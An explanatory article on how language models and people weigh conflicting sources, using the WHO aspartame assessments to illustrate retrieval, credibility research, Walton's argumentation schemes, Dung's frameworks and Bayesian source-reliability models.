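# How AI systems weigh sources, arguments and values on contested claims

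## Contested claims and the choices behind an answer

Some of the questions people ask chatbots and AI search tools involve contested claims, on which informed people or credible sources disagree about facts, values or both. Most of these systems run on language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of existing text. When sources disagree, an answer has to rely on some more than others or report the disagreement. An answer that reports the disagreement still puts one side first and may give it more or less space than the other.

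Whether aspartame causes cancer is one such contested claim. Aspartame is an artificial sweetener used since the 1980s in diet drinks, chewing gum, yogurt and toothpaste. On 14 July 2023, two expert bodies connected to the World Health Organization (WHO) published their assessments of it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), WHO's cancer research agency, classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". The Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which WHO runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, kept the acceptable daily intake at up to 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 2,800 mg for a 70 kg adult. WHO's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023) reports both assessments and calculates that, at 200 to 300 mg a can, this adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans of diet drink a day to exceed the limit,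 assuming no aspartame from other food. That is around ten times what most people consume, according to The Star's *WHO cancer arm deems aspartame "possible carcinogen"; consumption limits unchanged* (2023).

### How both verdicts can be right

IARC and JECFA were answering different questions. IARC identifies hazards by asking whether an agent can cause cancer through any kind of exposure, and it grades the strength of the evidence. "Possibly carcinogenic", or Group 2B, is the third highest of its four levels. The grade doesn't measure how likely a given dose is to cause cancer, so two agents in the same group can differ greatly in the danger they pose. JECFA assesses risk, the probability of harm under particular conditions, in this case eating and drinking. Hazard identification is only the first step of that work. Food Safety Magazine's *JECFA Concludes Safety of 15 Food Flavorings, Aspartame*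 lists the remaining steps as hazard characterization, dietary exposure assessment and risk characterization.

IARC's and JECFA's verdicts on aspartame are compatible partly because hazard differs from risk, and partly because both panels thought the evidence was weak. Neither body found that aspartame is dangerous in large doses and harmless in small ones. Their *Summary of findings of the evaluation of aspartame* (2023) gives the reasoning. IARC's working group based its grade on three studies of people who drank artificially sweetened beverages. All three found a positive association with liver cancer, either overall or in important subgroups, but the group could not rule out chance, bias or confounding (some other difference between the drinkers and everyone else that explains the cancers). The two bodies also discuss a French study of about 100,000 people, which found statistical associations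 with health risks at intakes 20 or 40 times below the limit. If those associations were causal, staying under the limit would not remove the risk. JECFA kept the limit because it saw no convincing evidence that swallowing aspartame does harm, and because the gut breaks aspartame down completely into substances that common foods also release.

### Four choices

Anyone who answers the aspartame question, whether a panel, a journalist or a chatbot, has to choose which data to look at, which sources to trust, how much proof to require and which values to use in deciding what to do.

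IARC admits only publicly available studies and reports, while JECFA may also use studies done for regulators. Their evidence on aspartame differed little, because the European Food Safety Authority had already put many unpublished studies on its website. But they disagreed about how to treat the liver cancer studies, which recorded intake of artificially sweetened drinks, not aspartame itself. IARC's group accepted the drinks as a good proxy, given the countries and years involved, whereas JECFA listed such proxies among the weaknesses of the human studies.

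The choice of sources was most contentious for the animal evidence. JECFA reviewed 12 studies of animals that consumed aspartame, and the only positive results came from one team, Soffritti and colleagues at the Ramazzini Institute in Italy. Whether to believe positive results from a single laboratory depends partly on the laboratory and partly on its methods, and the panels argued about the methods. IARC's group objected, for instance, that two of the studies exposed animals before birth but did not account for which animals were littermates. Pups from one litter share genes and may respond alike, so an effect in a few litters can look like an effect in many unrelated animals.

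Readers of the two verdicts also had to choose between sources. In ISA's *Response to World Health Organization Reviews of Aspartame*, the sweetener industry's trade association dismissed IARC as "not a food safety body" and pointed out that pickled vegetables share the 2B category. The category does ignore intake, but the association benefits if readers stop there, and theorists of argument include possible bias among the critical questions to ask about any appeal to authority. IARC and JECFA also read many of the same studies, and three of the seven observers at IARC's meeting later served on JECFA's panel, according to IARC's *Aspartame, Methyleugenol, and Isoeugenol* (2024). Treating their agreement about the weak evidence as two separate findings would therefore count much of it twice.

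IARC and JECFA barely differ on how strong the evidence from human studies is. IARC calls it "limited", and the two bodies explain that JECFA's equivalent term is "not convincing". They differ in how they act on that evidence. Under IARC's rules, limited evidence in humans is enough for Group 2B. JECFA has no categories, only an intake limit, which it leaves unchanged when the evidence doesn't convince it. How much proof should be enough depends on how harmful a mistake in either direction would be, a problem philosophers call inductive risk.

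IARC makes no health recommendations, but *Aspartame can still be used as a sweetener despite possible liver cancer* (Bardsley, 2023) quotes WHO's director of nutrition, Francesco Branca, advising "a bit of moderation". He did not call for companies to withdraw products or for consumers to stop altogether. WHO separately recommends cutting down on sugar and suggests not using sweeteners to control weight. A sensible decision therefore depends on what a person would drink instead and on their values, that is, how they rank a small and uncertain cancer risk against weight, teeth and pleasure. A parent buying drinks for a child and an adult trying to give up sugary cola could accept all the same facts and still choose differently.

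### From question to answer

A chatbot could tell one user that WHO's cancer agency thinks aspartame may cause cancer and tell another that WHO's experts consider it safe within the daily limit. Both answers would be based on WHO documents. Which answer a user gets depends on the stage at which the model receives its sources and how those sources are processed before it answers.

A model draws on its training text, documents retrieved at the time of the question, and what the user says. The training text includes newspapers, journals, forums and advertising, and a claim from it can appear in an answer with no indication of who made it. The user may paste in an article, remark that "my doctor says it's fine", or ask a leading question.

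In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents for the question, places them in the model's input, and the model answers from them. Developers adopted it largely because models that rely only on their training often make up facts. But fetched documents can contradict one another or the model's training, and researchers call either situation a knowledge conflict. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) traces conflicts between documents to ambiguous names, outdated pages, and false or misleading information. Conflicts with training arise easily. For example, a model whose training text ended in early 2023 would have learned that IARC had never evaluated aspartame, and a page fetched today would contradict that.

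Suppose a user asks such a system, "Does aspartame cause cancer?" The system first turns the question into a search query, and its wording affects which sources the system finds. "Aspartame cancer risk" will tend to bring up different pages from "aspartame acceptable daily intake". The search may return hundreds of pages, but only a few go into the model's input, and the rest have no further effect on the answer. If the system keeps five pages and they are all news stories about the same WHO release, they amount to one report rather than five. They lack evidence independence, which is the degree to which reports rest on separate observations rather than one shared origin.

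The model reads the chosen text together with its context, such as the publisher's name, the date and the user's remarks. It can misread technical terms at this stage. For example, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) uses "possibly carcinogenic" to grade the strength of evidence, but in ordinary English the phrase sounds like an estimate of danger.

Weighing is harder to locate, because a language model normally has no separate component that scores each source and adds up the scores. It computes its output from the whole input at once, using what it learned in training. Saying that a model gives a source weight therefore means that its answer would have been different without that source or with another name on it. Likelihood ratios, from probability theory, offer a standard for how large that difference should be.

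The last choice is wording. "Some studies have linked aspartame to liver cancer" and "experts found no convincing evidence that aspartame causes cancer" are both defensible summaries of the 2023 reviews, but they would lead a reader to different decisions about consuming it. In many current products, the model also writes new queries after reading the early results, so it repeats the search, selection and reading several times before answering.

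### Credibility and vigilance

Source credibility can mean how far a source deserves belief, given its competence, honesty and record. Psychologists instead measure perceived credibility, which is how believable a source seems to its audience. Carl Hovland's group at Yale contributed much to the experimental study of perceived credibility. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave history students identical articles and varied the name printed at the end. For example, they attributed an article on atomic submarines either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. An experiment that changes only the source named beside a text is a label swap. Researchers now run label swaps on language models to measure source preference, which is a model's tendency to favour information because of the name attached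 to it when the content is equal.

Hovland and Weiss asked their students only how trustworthy each source was. The classic pair of components, expertise and trustworthiness, comes from a 1953 book by Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley. Later researchers proposed adding goodwill, dynamism, objectivity and other components, but Choi and Stvilia (2015), in *Web Credibility Assessment*, found that the original pair was the most frequently used in the literature. Crano and Riffat, in *The Demise of Trust*, define expertise as a source's perceived capacity to produce valid information. Trustworthiness concerns whether the source wants to inform or to persuade for its own gain. A source generally needs both expertise and trustworthiness. The sweetener association presumably knows a great deal about sweeteners but has a motive to be selective, while a well-meaning friend may have no such motive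 but know little about the subject.

All of this literature concerns perceived credibility, which depends on the receiver's judgment, as Choi and Stvilia stress. A confident fraud can seem highly credible. Evidence that people or models favour a source does not show whether they should believe it.

Receivers also base their impressions of a source on different things. In *Persuasive Technology*, the psychologist B. J. Fogg separates presumed credibility, which rests on general assumptions about a type of source, from reputed credibility, which rests on what third parties report. His web examples are an address ending in .org and a site that has won a magazine's award. Someone who believes IARC because it is a UN agency is relying on presumed credibility, while someone who believes it because a respected oncologist recommends its reports is relying on reputed credibility. Schuster and colleagues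 apply the distinction to language models. They treat the contrast between, say, a government agency and a social media user as one of presumed credibility, and use newspaper circulation and follower counts to represent reputation. These counts fit Fogg's definition only loosely, since a large following is at best an indirect recommendation. Fogg lists two further bases for credibility, first impressions of how a site looks and first-hand experience of it over time.

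Evaluating a claim means judging its content as well as its source. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others, some directed at the source and some at the content. Hearers judge whether the source is competent and benevolent, on this topic and in these circumstances. Their example is a woman whose word on Japanese prints is good, though less so when she is selling one. Hearers also judge whether the content fits what they already believe. A blog post claiming that aspartame builds up in the liver would fail on content whoever wrote it, because no aspartame gets past the gut intact.

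Sperber and colleagues distinguish three cases in which a message contradicts an existing belief. If the source is unreliable, the hearer can reject the message. If the source is authoritative and the old belief is weak, the hearer can correct the belief. If the source is trusted and the belief is firm, the hearer has to either trust the source less or revise the belief, and it is not obvious which. The same problem arises in a knowledge conflict, when a good document contradicts what a model learned in training. Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust, but it is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues observe that people walk through crowds without fear largely because everyone is paying some attention to everyone else.

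Whether anything similar happens inside a language model is an open question, but researchers can use the distinctions without answering it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) explicitly does this, testing separately whether a model can identify the source with the better record and whether that record changes the model's final choice. People who talk about "checking a source" tend not to distinguish the two.

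### What each kind of evidence can show

Theories of argument, probability and value supply a standard for how a careful reasoner ought to weigh sources, but they cannot show whether any model meets it. Controlled experiments can establish that a name or a repeated report changes a model's answer, because the experimenter alters only that one thing. However, the conditions are artificial. Hovland and Weiss warned that their findings applied to a "captive audience", and Schuster and colleagues invent newspapers and agencies to screen out what models have learned about real ones, so their results give no direct evidence of how models treat real ones. Such experiments also measure behaviour without showing the inner workings behind it. Analyses of reasoning can identify the pattern of argument in the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer, but a serious limitation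 is that the trace may not reflect what produced the answer. Audits put questions to deployed products and record which sources come back. They capture what users actually receive, but the search index, the model and the developer's instructions all affect the result at once, so an auditor who finds a slant can seldom tell which of them caused it. The company may also have changed the product by the time the results are published.

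## Argumentation schemes and critical questions

Anyone who concludes that aspartame is safe because JECFA says so is relying on an expert committee's word. People reason this way about medicines, bridges and tax returns, mostly because they can't check for themselves. Logic textbooks used to list such appeals to authority among the fallacies. The philosopher Douglas Walton spent much of his career arguing that many of them are reasonable and working out how to recognise the ones that aren't. His main tool was the argumentation scheme, a common pattern of argument that supports its conclusion until someone successfully challenges it. Most of his schemes come with critical questions, the standard challenges that an argument of that pattern must withstand.

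Aristotle collected patterns of argument in his *Topics*. Walton described about thirty in a 1996 book, and the standard collection is now *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), which he wrote with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno.

### The scheme for expert opinion

Most of these schemes are defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable to accept the conclusion for now, but new information may require withdrawing it. The usual example is a bird called Tweety. If all birds fly and Tweety is a bird, then Tweety must fly, and anyone who learns that Tweety can't fly has to reject one of the premises. If birds only generally fly, someone who learns that Tweety is a penguin no longer has a reason to expect Tweety to fly, even though both premises are still true. Arguments from expert opinion are defeasible in the same way, because a real expert can be wrong even within their own field.

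Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, sets out the 2008 version of the scheme. With E for the source, S for a subject and A for a claim, it runs:

- Major premise: E is an expert in S, and A belongs to S.
- Minor premise: E asserts that A is true.
- Conclusion: A is true.

Walton's original version, from 1989, concluded only that A "may plausibly be taken to be true", and that is still how to read it. The six critical questions are:

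1. Expertise: how credible is E as an expert?
2. Field: does E's expertise cover the field that A is in?
3. Opinion: what did E say that implies A?
4. Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable?
5. Consistency: does A fit with what other experts say?
6. Backup evidence: does E's assertion rest on evidence?

*Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* (Godden and Walton, 2007) traces these questions to the general test that an argument's premises should be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. The field question tests the major premise and the opinion question tests the minor one. The other four test whether the premises, even if true, are sufficient.

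### Six questions for JECFA

The argument to test is "JECFA says aspartame is safe at normal intake, so it is."

JECFA does well on expertise because its job is to assess food additives, including how much of them people consume. Walton adds sub-questions about whether the source is biased, honest and conscientious. Conscientiousness is the easiest of these for an outsider to check, and JECFA's review of both the animal and the human studies is evidence of it.

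The field question limits which claims an expert source can support. JECFA's field covers whether a given dose of aspartame harms people, but not whether someone trying to lose weight should switch from cola to diet cola, since that also depends on what sweeteners do for weight and on what the person cares about. An answer that cites JECFA as support for the switch is relying on it outside its field.

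The opinion question changes the argument most. JECFA kept its daily limit, but "safe at normal intake" follows from that only with a further premise about how much people consume. This premise is easy to supply for adults, because most of them consume far less than the limit. But a 20 kg child would reach the limit with about 2.7 to 4 cans of diet drink a day, before counting any other food, and some children may drink that much on a hot day. The claim therefore needs rewording as "safe within the daily limit, which most people don't approach".

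Trustworthiness is awkward to apply to a committee, which has no personal character. The closest substitute is to ask about its members' interests and its past record. Godden and Walton treat bias as part of the expertise question, so the trustworthiness and expertise questions overlap here. A reader may also fairly ask who paid for the unpublished studies that JECFA can draw on, though outsiders can see many of those on aspartame, which addresses some of the concern.

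IARC's "possibly carcinogenic" classification is consistent with JECFA's conclusion, since it concerns hazard, not risk. The Ramazzini Institute team is a better example of expert disagreement because its animal studies did report cancers, though both panels found fault with those studies.

JECFA had evidence, so it satisfies the last question as worded. But part of its case was that nobody had convincingly shown harm. This is an argument from ignorance, also a defeasible pattern, which assumes here that people would know by now if aspartame were harmful. The critical question for this pattern is how thoroughly people have looked for harm. JECFA also had a positive reason, the way the gut breaks aspartame down, so its verdict depends less on how thorough the search was.

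The argument still holds, but its conclusion is narrower. Godden and Walton warn that an argument can pass all the questions and still fail, because the list covers only the typical ways such arguments fail.

### Sources who are not experts

Argument from position to know resembles argument from expert opinion, but Mizrahi (2019) points out that its source doesn't have to be an expert. A passer-by who knows the streets can say where City Hall is. A drinks company is in a position to know how much aspartame it puts in a can, even if it knows little about cancer. The scheme has only three critical questions: whether the source is in a position to know, whether it is honest, and whether it really made the assertion.

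Argument from popular opinion, a much weaker scheme, starts from what most people, or everyone in some group, accept. One critical question is what evidence, such as a poll, shows that people accept the claim, but even a perfect poll would show only what they believe. Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, calls the plain version fallacious. He is less critical of a version in which the group is specially placed to know the answer, which he treats as argument from position to know with a group as the source. An argument that begins "Everyone knows sweeteners are bad for you" therefore needs some explanation of how people came to know this.

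### Who has to bring the evidence

Suppose someone asks whether JECFA is biased and says nothing more. It isn't obvious whether the question alone weakens the argument from JECFA's expertise. Walton argued in 1996 that any appropriate critical question shifts the burden of proof back to the person making the argument, who must answer it or give up the conclusion. Robert Pinto objected that critical questions only indicate where counter-evidence might lie, and that the critic still has to find it.

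Walton came to think that each view was right about some questions. In 2001 Chris Reed asked him whether an argument diagram could show critical questions as ordinary statements. He answered that he couldn't see how, because some questions defeat an argument as soon as someone asks them, while others do nothing until evidence backs them up. The solution in Carneades, a computer system for evaluating arguments, was to decide the matter question by question. Its version of the expert scheme has three kinds of premise:

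- Ordinary premises: E is an expert in the subject, A falls within it, and E asserts A.
- An assumption: E's assertion rests on evidence.
- Exceptions: E is personally unreliable, or A conflicts with what other experts say.

The arguer has to defend an assumption when someone questions it, so asking which studies JECFA read suspends the argument until somebody names them. The challenger, however, has to show that an exception applies. Just asking "could they be biased?" does not suspend the argument, and the arguer may reply that the committee is reliable unless somebody shows otherwise.

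The division is sensible because anyone could suspend an expert's conclusion if asking about bias were enough, and experts could refuse to show their work if asking for evidence were never enough. But sorting the questions doesn't settle everything, because people can ask the same question mildly or as an objection, as Walton and Godden (2005) observe in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*. Someone might ask a parent who chooses diet cola to cut a child's sugar, "Are there alternatives?" If the parent replies, "None that I can think of. Can you?", the burden returns to the questioner, who now has to suggest one, such as water. If the questioner meant from the start that there was a better choice, the question contained a claim that the questioner had to support.

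All of this assumes two parties. Someone reading alone has no opponent to produce evidence of bias or disagreement, and neither does a chatbot answering a single question. Unless they look for exceptions themselves, either may miss one because nobody raised it.

### Attacking a conclusion or attacking a link

Critical questions also differ in how they defeat an argument. The philosopher John Pollock separated rebutting defeaters, which give a reason to think the conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters, which give a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion. In his example, an object looks red, and we then learn that a red light is shining on it. This undercuts the inference that the object is red, because white things also look red in that light, but it doesn't show that the object is some other colour.

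A sound study finding that ordinary amounts of aspartame cause liver cancer would rebut JECFA's verdict that aspartame is safe, while proof that a manufacturer had paid the committee's members would undercut it. The undercutter would remove JECFA's verdict as a reason to think aspartame safe, but it wouldn't provide a reason to think aspartame dangerous. Someone who argues that "the industry paid for that study, so aspartame must be harmful" is treating an undercutter as a rebutter. People easily make this mistake because both kinds of attack lead them to stop relying on the expert.

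A critic can also challenge a premise. Walton gives the real case of a marble statue of a youth that the Getty Museum bought in 1985 for seven million dollars as an ancient Greek work. The geologist Stanley Margolis argued that magnesium had leached out of the stone's surface, that this takes centuries, and that no forger could therefore have made the statue. In the 1990s the marine chemist Miriam Kastner produced the same change in a laboratory. Her result refuted the premise that the change takes centuries, but it did not show that the statue was a fake. The museum's label, as Walton quotes it, gives the date as "about 530 BC, or modern forgery".

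### Calculating which arguments survive

When arguments attack other arguments that are themselves under attack, working out which ones to accept takes some care. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a general method for doing this. His abstract argumentation frameworks ignore the content of the arguments and record only which arguments there are and which ones attack which.

A set of arguments defends an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by some member of the set. F(X) is the set of all arguments that a set X defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set X for which F(X) = X. With finitely many arguments, repeatedly applying F, starting from the empty set, produces it once the set stops changing. The grounded extension is the most cautious position Dung defined, since it includes an argument only when a chain of defence leads back to arguments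 that nothing attacks.

An invented case needs three arguments:

- A: an expert panel judged a sweetener safe, so it is safe.
- B: a manufacturer paid for the main study behind the panel's verdict, so the verdict is no reason to think the sweetener safe.
- C: a team with no industry money repeated the study and got the same result, so the funding is no reason to discount it.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C. The calculation then goes as follows:

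1. The empty set defends only arguments that have no attackers, so F(∅) = {C}.
2. The set {C} also defends A, because A's only attacker is B and C attacks B. It doesn't defend B, because nothing in the set attacks C. So F({C}) = {A, C}.
3. Applying F again gives {A, C}, so the calculation stops.

Before the replication, the only arguments were A, which supports the panel's verdict, and B, which attacks A. Nothing attacked B, so the grounded extension was {B} and the verdict was not accepted. The replication added C, which reinstates A by attacking B, although C is not about the panel. The grounded extension is now {A, C}, and the verdict is accepted.

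The method also shows when to stay undecided. If two experts contradict each other and nothing else is relevant, each argument attacks the other. The empty set defends neither, so the grounded extension is empty. Walton describes a similar case with two experts, Bob and Bill, whose arguments cancel out until someone produces evidence that Bill has lied. That evidence undercuts Bill's argument, so Bob's conclusion becomes acceptable.

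The calculation is mechanical, but someone has to decide which arguments attack which, including whether the replication answers the funding charge. If the new team copied a flaw in the original design, it may have reproduced a wrong answer, and the attack from C to B shouldn't be there. One could also treat the replication as a separate argument for safety. The sweetener would then be judged safe on the new team's evidence, while the panel's verdict would still be rejected. The framework gives no basis for choosing between these readings, because it records only the attacks between arguments and not their content.

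Abstract argumentation frameworks do not distinguish strong attacks from weak ones. A rumour about funding and a confession of fraud defeat a panel's argument equally, as long as nothing attacks them. Value-based frameworks instead let an audience's ranking of values decide whether an attack succeeds. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) argues that language models have no checkable component for attack graphs, critical questions or burdens of proof, and proposes keeping records of these outside the model.

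### Objections to the theory

The most visible problem is the list itself. Lumer counts 104 schemes in the 2008 collection, 60 main ones and 44 variants, and finds that 49 have no critical questions. He thinks the list is still far from complete, and compares learning it to learning a language by memorising sentences instead of grammar. The boundaries between schemes are also unclear. Blair (1998), in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning*, asks why argument from sign, such as inferring a bear from its tracks, is separate from reasoning about causes. He also asks how general a scheme should be. If a doctor has prescribed ibuprofen for an arthritic knee, the argument for taking it could fall under a scheme about medical treatment or a broader one about following an authority's advice on any problem.

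Godden and Walton reply that a classification only has to suit its purpose, so several can coexist. There is also some evidence that people can use this one. A group including Walton and Reed wrote a decision tree for the 60 main schemes and had annotators apply it to 505 arguments. The annotators classified 97 percent of them, using 38 of the schemes. Their agreement score (Cohen's kappa) was 0.723, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable for a task with so many categories, and it answers the worry that the overlaps make the list unusable. However, annotators can agree on how to classify an argument even if the classification is a poor guide to which arguments are sound.

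The lack of weights seems more serious for anyone deciding between sources. Walton says that an argument from expert opinion grows stronger as its proponent answers more of the questions, but the scheme includes no measure of how much stronger. The consistency question also makes no distinction between one dissenter and half the field. Blair adds that calling all these arguments tentative hides how much they vary in strength. If a specialist has examined a patient's knee and prescribed ibuprofen in line with standard practice, and no warning applies to the patient, the case for taking it is very strong.

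Carneades attaches weights to arguments, but its users have to supply them. Under its ordinary standard, a conclusion is acceptable if the weightiest argument for it outweighs the weightiest argument against it. Because only the weightiest argument on each side counts, a second independent expert adds nothing unless that expert's argument outweighs the first expert's. Walton concedes that Carneades had no solution for how arguments add up. He noticed the gap in the statue case, where a second geologist's evidence had plainly made the statue's authenticity more plausible. Bayesian accounts of expert opinion give a rule for combining reports, but they require probabilities.

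Another question is why fitting a scheme should justify anything. Walton gathered his schemes largely from arguments people make, and as Blair points out, the fact that people argue in a certain way doesn't show that they should. Pinto also objected that some arguments fit a scheme but give no support to their conclusions, for instance because a premise is false. Godden and Walton have a good answer to Pinto, which is that deductively valid arguments can also have false premises, and this doesn't make validity worthless.

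Blair's explanation, which Godden and Walton largely adopt, is that refusing the conclusion would be inconsistent. Someone who accepts the premises and the pattern, and knows of no exception, can reject the conclusion only by assuming an exception without evidence. That reasoning works once the pattern has been accepted, but it doesn't show which patterns deserve acceptance, so a believer in horoscopes could use it too. Walton and Giovanni Sartor later offered a more practical defence, that good schemes lead reasoners with limited time and knowledge to true beliefs and correct choices, which would make a scheme's value depend on how often it leads to them.

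Lumer wants this dependence stated openly. By his standard, an argument must guarantee that its conclusion is true, probably true or otherwise acceptable, and he judges that 79 of the 104 schemes fail. He thinks simple additions would repair 18 schemes, including the expert scheme. The main addition to the expert scheme is a statistical premise, roughly that what experts assert within their field is true in the large majority of cases.

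That premise may be false in some fields. In 2013 Mizrahi cited studies in which experts did only slightly better than chance, and concluded that arguments from expert opinion are weak even when their premises are true. Walton replies that Mizrahi was testing a simplified version, "E says A, therefore A", that omits the critical questions. This reply is fair, but it supports arguments from expert opinion only if experts who pass the six questions are right more often than experts in general. Checking this requires records of how often they have been right.

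## Source trust as a matter of probability

Probability theory supplies the weights that argumentation schemes lack. It treats a source's report as evidence and asks how much more probable the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. That number is the report's likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds on the claim:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

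Suppose a source would report harm with probability 0.8 if a sweetener were harmful and 0.2 if it were harmless. The ratio of these probabilities is 4, so a report of harm moves the odds that the sweetener is harmful from 1:9 (a probability of 10%) to 4:9 (about 31%). A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. A source that calls every product harmful is right about all the harmful ones, but its reports have a ratio of 1 because it would make them whether or not the product was harmful.

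### A source that may be guessing

Listeners rarely know these probabilities directly. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) derived them from two simpler quantities, r and a. The source is reliable with probability r, in which case it affirms the claim if the claim is true and denies it if the claim is false. Otherwise, it affirms the claim with probability a, whether or not the claim is true. Bovens and Hartmann used the same model for witnesses in a 2003 book.

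- If the claim is true, the source affirms it with probability r + (1 − r)a.
- If the claim is false, only an unreliable source affirms it, so the probability is (1 − r)a.

Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

1 + r / ((1 − r)a)

Real sources don't usually answer at random. In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) defend random answering as a minimal model of a source whose workings the listener doesn't know. The parameter a can also represent bias, since a source with a motive to affirm the claim has a high a.

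Suppose a listener gives a sweetener industry body and a group campaigning against sweeteners the same even chance of being reliable (r = 0.5). An unreliable industry body would hardly ever say that its product causes harm, so let a = 0.05 for the industry body and 0.9 for the campaign group. If the industry body admits harm, the ratio is 21, which raises odds of 1:9 to a probability of 70%. If the campaign group makes the same claim, the ratio is about 2.1 and the probability rises to only 19%. Because the listener trusts both equally, the difference comes entirely from how likely each would be to claim harm if it were unreliable.

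That is the probabilistic case for giving extra weight to statements against interest. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, accepts that such statements can be costly signals, but points out that an unexpected position doesn't by itself show that the statement is authentic or that the speaker gave anything up by making it. He cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who advises persuaders to admit a weakness first because audiences may take the admission as a sign of honesty. An industry body might concede a small risk for the same reason. In the model, this motive raises *a*, and at *a* = 0.3 the ratio falls from 21 to about 4.3.

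### Several reports

The ratios of independent reports multiply. Three reports with a ratio of 4 each have a combined ratio of 64, which moves odds of 1:9 to 64:9, or about 88%. If the three are newspaper stories based on one press release, their combined ratio is only 4 and the probability is about 31%. Reports are independent in this sense if, once we fix whether the claim is true, one report doesn't make another more likely. Accurate sources will still agree often because they are accurate.

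A reader often can't tell whether reports share an origin, and even a small chance that they do can make a claim much less probable. Suppose a claim starts at 10% probability and three sources, each right 80% of the time, affirm it. If the reports are independent, the probability rises to 88%. With a 10% chance that all three come from one origin, it rises only to 69%, and with a 50% chance, to 41%. The difference is large because three independent sources would all affirm a false claim only 0.8% of the time, while a single origin would do so 20% of the time.

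However, separate sources aren't always better than one. In an example from Bovens and Hartmann, two positive readings from one instrument raise the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 80%, while single readings from two instruments raise it to only 77%. Both r and a are 0.2 in this example, so an unreliable instrument would seldom give two positive readings in a row, and two such readings are therefore evidence that the instrument is reliable. This works only if the instrument takes a fresh measurement each time, whereas a person who repeats a claim usually hasn't checked it again.

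Sources may also contradict each other. Suppose one source has been right in 7 of 8 past reports and another in 4 of 8, as in a benchmark for language models by Zhang and colleagues. The first affirms a claim and the second denies it. If those records match the sources' true reliability and their errors are independent, the probability of getting these two reports is 7/8 × 4/8 if the claim is true and 1/8 × 4/8 if it is false, which favours the claim by 7:1. The second source doesn't affect the ratio because it is no more accurate than a coin toss. But eight reports make a short record. If every level of accuracy seemed equally likely beforehand, a source that was right 7 times out of 8 has an estimated 80% chance of being right next time, and the ratio falls to 4:1.

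### When a claim discredits its source

People who hear something implausible often think less of whoever said it, and the same model explains when they should. If the listener gives the claim a prior probability of h, the probability that the source is reliable changes from r to

hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

This is lower than r whenever h, the probability that a reliable source would affirm the claim, is less than a, the probability that an unreliable one would. The report is then more typical of an unreliable source. With h = 0.1, the campaign group's assertion lowers trust in the group from 50% to 10%, while the industry body's admission of the same claim raises trust in that body to 67%.

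Improbability alone therefore doesn't discredit a source. *Low prior probability and witness reliability* gives the example of a fair lottery, where any winning number is very improbable but announcing it doesn't make the announcer less credible. In a lottery with a million tickets, someone guessing would also have named that number only one time in a million, so h equals a and trust stays the same.

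This way of revising trust can entrench disagreement even when everyone follows the rules of probability. For example, two readers might give a newspaper an even chance of being reliable (a = 0.5) before it reports that a sweetener is harmful. The first reader already thought this 90% likely, so her trust in the newspaper rises to 64%. The second thought it 10% likely, so his trust falls to 17%. Both become more confident that the sweetener is harmful, but they now disagree about the newspaper. Its next report, on an unrelated topic, has a ratio of 4.6 for her and 1.4 for him.

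The philosopher Erik Olsson's model goes further by allowing for sources that are wrong more often than right. The listener spreads belief over every level of accuracy from 0 to 1 and, once the average falls below one half, treats a report as evidence against what it asserts. Suppose two listeners start with an average trust of two thirds, as in Merdes and colleagues' simulations, and hear a source affirm the same claim three times. A listener who starts out 50% confident in the claim goes up to 67%, 80% and then 90%. One who starts at 10% goes up to 18% and 21%, then down to 19%, because by the third report he expects the source to be wrong. Olsson used such simulations in 2013 to study how groups polarise.

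Part of this effect comes from a shortcut in Olsson's model, whose agents update belief and trust separately after each report and ignore the correlation that the report creates between them. If the sceptical listener did the full calculation, he would go from 10% to 18%, 25% and 31%. But Merdes and colleagues argue that the full calculation gives too much influence to the listener's initial trust, whose effect further reports don't remove. For example, someone who starts out evenly balanced between trusting and distrusting a source learns nothing from it, however many reports it makes.

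Their simulations also raise doubts about whether revising trust in this way helps. Each simulated agent received ten reports from one source and started with no information about the claim. Agents who revised their trust were hardly more accurate than agents who kept it fixed at about two thirds, and neither kind could detect a consistent liar. An agent who starts by trusting a liar comes to believe the lies, which then make the liar look reliable. Checking past reports against known outcomes avoids this problem, but often nobody has a record of the outcomes.

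### The expert scheme as a network

*The appeal to expert opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) turns Walton's scheme into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables affect the probabilities of others. Two of Walton's six critical questions, on expertise and trustworthiness, become variables. Expertise affects whether the source's beliefs are accurate, and trustworthiness affects whether the source reports them honestly.

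A simplified version shows how the two interact. Let experts always be right, let non-experts guess, and let untrustworthy sources say the opposite of what they believe. If the source is an expert with probability e and trustworthy with probability t, the likelihood ratio is

(et + (1 − e)/2) / (e(1 − t) + (1 − e)/2)

| Probability of expertise | Probability of trustworthiness | Likelihood ratio |
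|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

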